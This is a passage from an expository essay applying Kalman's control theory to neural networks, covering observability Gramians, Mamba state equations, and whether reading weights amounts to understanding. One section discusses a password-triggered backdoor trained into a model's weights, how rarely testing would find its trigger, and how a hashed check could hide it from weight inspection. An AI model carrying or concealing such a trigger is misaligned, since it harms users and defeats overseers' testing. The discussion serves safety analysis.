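| Layer 2, unit 1 | 0.464 | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.075 |
| Layer 2, unit 2 | 0.073 | −0.438 | −0.438 | 0.002 |

Squaring the effects gives each unit's entry in the Gramians. Both layer-1 units therefore get an observability of 0, even though y depends on x only through them. Yet one of them gets the highest importance score.

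The layer-1 units have zero observability because Moon set the transition matrix A to zero, as if no hidden unit affected another. But layer 2 is computed from layer 1, so the layer-1 units affect the output one step later, through layer 2. Putting the connections between layers back into A gives the layer-1 units observabilities of about 0.07 and 0.14. Hamadouche and Hussain avoid the problem by using derivatives of the logits with respect to each layer.

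A separate problem is that the importance scores rank the units by controllability alone. With a single input, the product of the two Gramians has only one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, and that eigenvector is proportional to the effects of x on the units. The corresponding Hankel singular value, 0.288, is the size of the derivative of y with respect to x.

A more useful measure is the effect of x on a unit multiplied by the unit's total effect on y. It is 0.200 and 0.088 for the layer-1 units and 0.320 and −0.032 for the layer-2 units, so the top unit is now in layer 2. The values in each layer add up to 0.288 because all of x's effect on y passes through both layers.

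These figures apply only near x = 0.5. At about x = −1.28, the activation of layer 1's first unit reaches its minimum and its derivative is zero. The unit would count as uncontrollable there under this method, although a larger change in x would change its activation.

### Networks built from linear state equations

Kalman's results need less adaptation when a network's transition rule is linear. In a reservoir network, the connections inside a recurrent layer are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. *Interpretable Design of Reservoir Computing Networks Using Realization Theory* (Miao, Narayanan and Li, 2022) uses controllability and observability to state exactly when a linear reservoir has no unnecessary units. It also presents a method for shrinking a linear reservoir without making it less accurate on its training data, and uses the result to help design nonlinear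 reservoirs.

S4, a design for processing long sequences, contains linear systems with constant matrices A, B and C set by training. A is usually diagonal, so each state variable decays at its own rate, like the separate tanks. Gilbert's version of the structure theorem implies that such a system with one input and one output is minimal if all its decay factors are different and neither B nor C contains a zero. Variables with the same decay factor can be merged.

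This applies to one linear system at a time. Real networks put nonlinear functions between layers, and a later layer may discard an earlier one's output. A system can therefore be minimal by itself and still contain state variables that have no effect on the network's final output.

Exact redundancy is unlikely after training, but some state variables may contribute very little, as with the two tanks that kept 0.5 and 0.51 of their water. Hankel singular values measure the size of such contributions. Moon cites work by Paul Schwerdtner, Jules Berman and Benjamin Peherstorfer that includes these values in the training objective to make the trained models easier to compress.

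The S6 design, which is the core of the Mamba models, lets the current token change the matrices. Zattra and colleagues give its rule for each feature of the input:

x(k) = e^(AΔ(k)) x(k−1) + A^(−1)(e^(AΔ(k)) − I) B(k)u(k)

y(k) = C(k)x(k)

Here I is the identity matrix, and the token determines B, C and the positive number Δ. For a single state variable with A = −1 and B = 1, the system keeps 90% of its old state and adds 10% of the input if Δ is 0.1, but keeps 5% and adds 95% if Δ is 3. A token can therefore preserve most of the state or overwrite most of it. One version of Mamba has 2,048 features with 16 state variables each, so these systems carry forward about 33,000 numbers per layer, however long the text is.

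The equations also restrict what one layer can track easily. Since e^(AΔ) is positive for any real A, no token can reverse the sign of a state variable, so the layer can't record whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even by flipping a sign at each 1. It could instead add up the 1s and leave later layers to tell odd totals from even ones, which gets harder as the total grows. Since A is diagonal, a token also can't make two state variables swap values, which would be the most direct way to follow a ball under cups that someone keeps swapping.

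Zattra and colleagues' own design, COFFEE, replaces the exponential with a simpler formula and makes Δ depend on the state instead of the token. They also remove redundant parameters by rescaling the state variables, as one can with the single tank, so that every entry of B is 1 and C is adjusted to compensate.

COFFEE reached nearly perfect accuracy on a task that requires recalling what followed an earlier token, with about a hundredth as many parameters and training sequences as S6. On MNIST it reached 97% accuracy with 3,585 parameters. These are small tests. The two designs also differ in several ways, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from making Δ depend on the state.

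## Whether access to the internal variables amounts to understanding

Researchers who look for belief states or calculate Gramians assume that a network's interior is worth reading. Kalman's theorem seems to support them, through an argument with three premises:

1. A system's behaviour determines only part of its interior.
2. Some of what we want to know about a neural network depends on the rest.
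3. We can read a network's interior, because every weight and activation is a number in a computer's memory.

The conclusion is that understanding a network requires reading its interior.

This argument is a reconstruction. Kalman proved a version of premise 1 for linear systems, while premises 2 and 3 come from later debates about neural networks. Most authors who apply control theory to neural networks have narrower aims. Charles (2018), in *Interpreting Deep Learning*, mentions Kalman only for the Kalman filter, which tracks a changing state from noisy measurements. Moon uses controllability and observability to rank units without mentioning Kalman. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) uses them to score how much each token influences a Mamba model's later states and outputs. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes versions of Mamba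 whose designers force the matrices into a standard form that guarantees controllability, and reports that this improves their predictions. Zattra and colleagues explain both of Kalman's descriptions, but as background for a new design. Hamadouche and Hussain aim to make networks smaller, and warn that the classical theory needs adapting because a network's inputs are samples from a dataset rather than signals an operator chooses.

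All of this work could succeed without anyone understanding the networks better.

### Two gearboxes

*Gears vs Behavior*, an essay posted on LessWrong, makes a similar argument without the control theory. A gearbox has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. With enough recordings, a statistical model could predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's almost perfectly, but its predictions would be the same whether the box held three gears or five. The essay calls a model "gears-level" if opening the box could prove it wrong even when all its predictions about the wheel are right.

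It gives four reasons to want such a model, even for someone who cares only about the wheel:

- A look at the gears immediately allows confident predictions.
- Measurements of the interior can make up for a shortage of recordings.
- Someone might attach a motor and turn the crank faster than any person has turned it.
- Someone might flip a switch on the box that disconnects the gears.

The first three reasons depend on gaps in the recordings. A complete record of the wheel's response at every speed would remove them, even though it still wouldn't show the number of gears. The switch is more like the plumber's new pipe, because it changes the system itself. (If we count the switch as an input, its effect is just one more gap in the recordings.)

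### Unobservable or untested

Kalman's theorem concerns what remains unknown after every possible experiment. *Realization theory of recurrent neural networks and rational systems* (2019) describes realization theory as an idealised problem with infinite data and no modelling error. This idealisation remains when the theory is extended beyond linear systems. *Discrete-time polynomial systems with inputs and outputs* (2026) develops a realization theory for systems with polynomial equations, but still starts from a given input-output map.

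A linear system's response to one brief pulse determines its response to any input, provided it starts from rest. No single test determines all of a neural network's responses. However, the complete behaviour of some tanh networks determines nearly every weight, so premise 1 can be almost false for a network if "behaviour" has the same meaning as in Kalman's theorem.

People who worry about hidden dangers in a network are usually worried about incomplete testing. For example, the password in the earlier model might have ten letters and set off harmful answers. Nothing here is unobservable, because the right prompt would reveal the harmful answers at once. But there are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,500 years.

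Testing can miss even a much more common trigger. If one ordinary prompt in a million causes the harmful answer, a test with 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of finding it. Testers would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day would receive such a prompt about 100 times a day.

A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero is unobservable in Kalman's sense. Its activation never affects the output, so no prompt can reveal it, and it can't harm anyone who uses the network unchanged. The danger to these users comes from untested responses, which Kalman's theorem doesn't cover.

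Reading the network's internals might still help testers find such a response, since the weights must contain some way of recognising the password, but this is not guaranteed. Websites store passwords in a scrambled form that is easy to check and very hard to reverse, and someone could build the same kind of check into a network. A reader of the weights might then find the check without learning the password.

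In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) studied whether a language model's state can be unobservable. They defined the state as the window of recent tokens the model reads. At each step, the window drops its oldest token and adds the one the model just produced. An observer who reads the output therefore knows the last t tokens in the window after t steps, and eventually all of them. An observer who also wrote the prompt knows the state from the start.

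This changes if the company running the model adds a system prompt that users can't see. Several different histories of the state can then produce the same text. (The "feelings" in the title are, partly in jest, internal histories of this kind.) However, users may be unable to identify a hidden prompt only because they haven't tried an input that would reveal it. For example, "Reply in English" and "Reply in English unless the user writes in French" produce the same replies until someone writes in French.

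An observer can also know the state without knowing what the model will do with it. Observability assumes that the observer has the system's equations, which for a language model means the weights. Someone who has the text can calculate every activation only if they also have the weights. Liu and colleagues conclude that models without hidden prompts cannot serve as Trojan horses, but their conclusion covers only malicious instructions stored in prompts. If a model has a password trained into its weights, an observer can see the whole state and still not expect the response.

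### When equal outputs are not enough

If a network never changes, its users can reasonably say that only its outputs matter, because two networks that answer every prompt the same way will do equal good and harm. But developers often train a network further, and two networks that agree on every input can respond very differently to the same training.

The network y = w2·w1·x has only two weights. It computes y = x with weights of 1 and 1, and also with weights of 10 and 0.1. Each version is trained for one step on the input x = 1, with a target output of 2 and half the squared error as the loss. The step adds to each weight the learning rate times the shortfall, 2 − y, times the other weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, the results are as follows.

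| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.0201 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.0002 |

The network with unequal weights almost reaches the target in one step, while the one with equal weights takes about 130 steps to get within 0.01 of it. Apart from a very small term, the output changes at each step by the learning rate times the shortfall times (w1² + w2²). This sum of squares is 2 for the equal weights and 100.01 for the unequal ones.

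At a learning rate of 0.05, the network with equal weights moves smoothly to 1.10. The other jumps to 6.0, then −13.9, then 56.5, and continues to diverge. As with the hidden growing modes in Kalman's examples, this divergence cannot be predicted from even a perfect description of the present outputs.

A defender of behavioural study can reply that a response to training is behaviour too, observed over a longer time, with the weights as the state and the training examples as inputs. An experimenter who can train a copy of the network can work out its weights from its outputs. Before training, the output is 1, which is the product of the two weights. After one training step, the output is 2.0002, from which the experimenter can calculate that the squares of the original weights add up to 100.01. The original weights must therefore be 10 and 0.1, except that their order is unknown and both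 could be negative, neither of which ever affects the output or any later training.

This reply is correct, and it shows that premise 2 depends on which experiments count as behaviour. Someone could tell the two networks apart by training copies of them, but not by sending prompts alone. For a network with billions of weights, training copies might take an impractical number of runs, and an owner who wanted to know the weights would read them directly.

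*Gears vs Behavior* gives a historical example of a record that failed when the system changed. In almost a century of economic data, unemployment was low when inflation was high, a pattern called the Phillips curve. This suggested that a government could keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high. But when central banks pursued more inflation, people began to expect it and acted accordingly, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were high together. In a 1976 paper, the economist Robert Lucas criticised using such patterns to choose policies. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had already used models of how individuals form expectations to predict that the pattern would break down.

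Phelps and Friedman, though, made assumptions about people's expectations and worked out the consequences, without observing those expectations directly. The example is good evidence for modelling a system's parts, but weaker evidence that one must be able to inspect them.

Some questions about a system may not concern its outputs. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, discuss their earlier proposal to define a system's functional states by its complete future behaviour, as Nerode did when grouping input histories. Under that definition, a recurrent network has the same structure as a table listing a response to every possible input history. If consciousness depends on internal mechanisms such as recurrence, the definition leaves out something essential. Kanai and Ma therefore add internal interventions and measurements to the definition,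 so two systems must also match in how disturbing one part affects the others.

They make only a conditional claim, and someone who thinks that behaviour is enough for consciousness would reject the condition. Kalman's theorem shows that systems with the same behaviour can differ internally, but not whether the difference matters for consciousness, so it can't be used to settle the disagreement.

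### Owning the equations

An engineer who measures a system's impulse response has to work out the state equations, whereas a neural network's owner already has them, exact and complete. Yet Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*). The opposite view, that "we know exactly how deep learning works", appears in a piece in Communications of the ACM.

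Both can be right, because they may mean different things by "how". Anyone can follow the arithmetic that turns a prompt into logits. It is much harder to explain in useful terms why the arithmetic gives one answer a higher logit than another, or to predict the model's output on a new kind of prompt without running it.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that an agent understands a property of a system if the agent contains an adequate model that tracks real regularities, stable principles connect that model to the system, and the model supports reliable prediction. Freeborn wrote this about networks that understand the world, but it also suits people trying to understand networks. Someone who has a network's weights can predict its outputs perfectly by running it, but that person has only consulted the network again and may have no idea which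 regularities produced the answer.

The four tanks show the same gap on a small scale. After the change of coordinates, their equations were complete and correct, but it was hard to see from them that only one combination of the variables mattered to the input-output relation. Finding that combination is routine for linear systems, but no comparable procedure exists for neural networks.

*Reading Made-Up Minds* compares a network to a compiled program, which also looks like meaningless numbers, and describes training as a compiler whose source is data. This comparison explains why seeing every number isn't enough to understand the network. But with a program, we know that someone once wrote a readable version that describes the method. Training data gives only examples of what the method should achieve, so there may be no short, readable version of the network to recover.

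*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* calls a network's blocks of numbers completely unintelligible in raw form. That may be true only for human readers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab found that leading language models, especially GPT-6 Astra, can interpret and modify another model's raw weights supplied as text. Willison found that Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, could interpret weights too.

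The weights have to fit into a prompt, which rules out even GPT-2 small, with its 124 million parameters. A person who receives such an explanation still needs a way to check it.

A description of the interior, like a description of behaviour, can fail on new inputs. Moon analysed a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. At the input (0.3, −0.2), the squared sensitivities of the three units in layer 1 to the input are 0.470, 0.136 and 0.092, so the first unit responds most. At (−2, −2), the values calculated from Moon's weights are about 0.002, 0.001 and 0.016, so the third unit responds most. (In Moon's published figures for this input, the first unit still responds most, but those figures don't match the weights.) A researcher who studied only the activations near the first input would wrongly expect the first unit to respond most at the second.

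### Two accounts of one network

Someone with complete access to a network must still choose which variables to describe it in. Kalman's theorem gives no reason to prefer one choice of coordinates over another. A nonlinear function such as tanh, applied to each unit separately, gives a reason to use the individual units, but one unit may still respond to many things that seem unrelated to a person.

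Researchers therefore look for coordinates that mean something to people. They can search for them in a trained network with sparse autoencoders, or train the network so that its own units are easier to interpret. Moon summarises work by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who took the second approach by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero. Small circuits performed tasks that involved understanding program code, and many of their units matched natural concepts. Gao and colleagues confirmed which parts of the network mattered by removing them. But the method requires specially trained models, and they demonstrated it only on fairly small ones with narrow tasks.

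According to *Reading Made-Up Minds*, the test of an interpretation is always to change something inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. When researchers increased the activation of one feature in a version of Anthropic's model Claude, the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Such an intervention provides much better evidence than a correlation, but more than one explanation can still fit the result.

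Take a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. It has three hidden units, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero:

h1 = a + b

h2 = ReLU(a − b)

h3 = ReLU(b − a)

y = (h1 + h2 + h3)/2

For the inputs 3 and 7, the units are 10, 0 and 4, and the output is 7. One researcher says the network finds the midpoint of the two numbers, h1/2, and adds half the gap between them, (h2 + h3)/2. Another says it finds the smaller number, (h1 − h2 − h3)/2, and adds the whole gap, h2 + h3. Both accounts are exactly right for every pair of inputs.

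To decide between them, someone removes the gap by setting h3 to 0. The output becomes 5, which is the midpoint, as the first researcher predicted. The second researcher objects that this also changed "the smaller number" from 3 to 5. To remove the gap and keep the smaller number at 3, the experimenter must also lower h1 to 6. The output is then 3, as the second researcher predicted. Each researcher's prediction is correct when the experiment is defined in terms of that researcher's variables.

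We might prefer the midpoint because a single unit stores it, apart from a factor of 2. Kanai and Ma propose a more general condition, that the states in an interpretation must be real distinctions in the system and that disturbing them must make a difference. This excludes a code that an observer fits to one recorded run, because the code would stop working after a disturbance. But it gives no reason to prefer the midpoint to the smaller number, since changing either one changes the output.

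Several interpretations of the same system can be useful. Charles notes that one can derive the Kalman filter from geometry, probability theory or least squares. These derivations suit people with different backgrounds, and each is easy to check because the filter consists of a few well-understood operations. For deep networks, Charles listed interpretations from physics, chemistry, information theory and many other fields, and compared the situation to a Rorschach inkblot test. Researchers tended to see the ideas of their own field in the networks. It was hard to tell which interpretations were compatible because there was no settled account of what the networks do.

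### Testing whether interpretations agree

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They turned this criterion into a test of whether two networks solve a task in the same way, which doesn't require specifying how either network solves it.

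1. Find the parts of network A that do not affect its performance on the task, and change or remove some of them. This gives a variant that should have the same interpretation as A.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn A's activations into the variant's, and how well one can turn them into network B's.
3. Record whether the variant is at least as close to A as B is.
4. Repeat this with many variants, and do the same with A and B exchanged.

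If A and B work in the same way, B should be as close to A as the variants are, so B should be closer in about half the comparisons. The score, called congruity, is then 1. It is 0 if the variants are always closer and 0.2 if they are closer 90% of the time in both directions.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting to detect duplicates, and made 100 networks for each method. All the networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same method scored high with each other. Networks with different sorting methods had an average score of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with networks that used counting. The test therefore separated the methods and showed which ones were related.

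They then used the task in which a language model has to continue a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models they examined solve it with one circuit and Pythia models of various sizes with another. The average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, researchers can interpret the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters by studying the one with 160 million.

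That would save a lot of work, but He and colleagues' results suggest some caution. Across their ten versions of the smaller Pythia model, the circuit for the same task varied from one to five heads. These circuits could share an interpretation, since Sun and Toneva point out that larger models can use more components for the same method. Still, measuring congruity among the ten versions would show whether any one of them can represent the others, let alone a larger model.

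The test also needs a circuit to start from, since someone has to know which parts of each network don't matter. The test would treat the midpoint and the smaller number as the same interpretation, because it relies on linear transformations and each set of variables is a linear transformation of the other. This is reasonable if coordinates are arbitrary, but not if we care which quantities the units store. Braun and colleagues found that how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on the type of solution each had learned, so a low score might reflect the type of solution rather than a different method.

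A high score doesn't explain either network. Two networks can work in exactly the same way without anyone knowing what that way is.

### What behavioural study does well

When researchers remove a circuit or amplify a feature, they judge the effect by the network's outputs, so a poor choice of test prompts weakens their conclusions as much as it weakens those of an ordinary behavioural test.

Behavioural tests also have an advantage over studies of a network's internals. If a network gives dangerous answers to 2% of realistic prompts, its developers can measure that rate without knowing the cause. A researcher who finds one mechanism behind dangerous answers and shows that it is inactive may still have missed another that produces the same answers.

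Often people only need to predict a system's outputs. *Gears vs Behavior* accepts that black-box models can do this very well when there is plenty of data and neither the inputs nor the system will change. Recht describes a range of such models for control engineers. The simplest predict the next output as a weighted sum of past inputs and outputs, and others use neural networks. Feedback can correct many of a model's errors, so controlling a system may take much less knowledge than explaining it. Recht has no general answer to how much less.

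Other sciences use several levels of description. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a commentary on a proposed physics-like theory of deep learning, gives biology and psychology as examples. We need biology to understand an organism's anatomy and psychology to describe what people do, and a complete account of neurons would not make psychology useless.

We can infer something about a system's interior from its behaviour when we know how the system was made. The gearbox essay suggests checking whether the wheel's rotation depends on how the crank moved earlier. If it doesn't, the box probably contains no flywheel, or only a small or disconnected one. The same reasoning applies to a neural network whose architecture and training data are public, because these limit what could plausibly be inside it.

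The essay's other example is a pair of dice that the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled 20,000 times in the nineteenth century. Some faces came up slightly too often. In 1979 the physicist Edwin Jaynes combined Wolf's records with two facts about how dice are made. Hollowing out the pips removes a little material from each face, and the last cut in making a cube is probably the hardest to get even. Jaynes concluded that the pips had shifted the centre of mass and that the white die was slightly shorter between its 3 and 4 faces than in the other two directions. Anyone who found Wolf's dice could check their dimensions with calipers.
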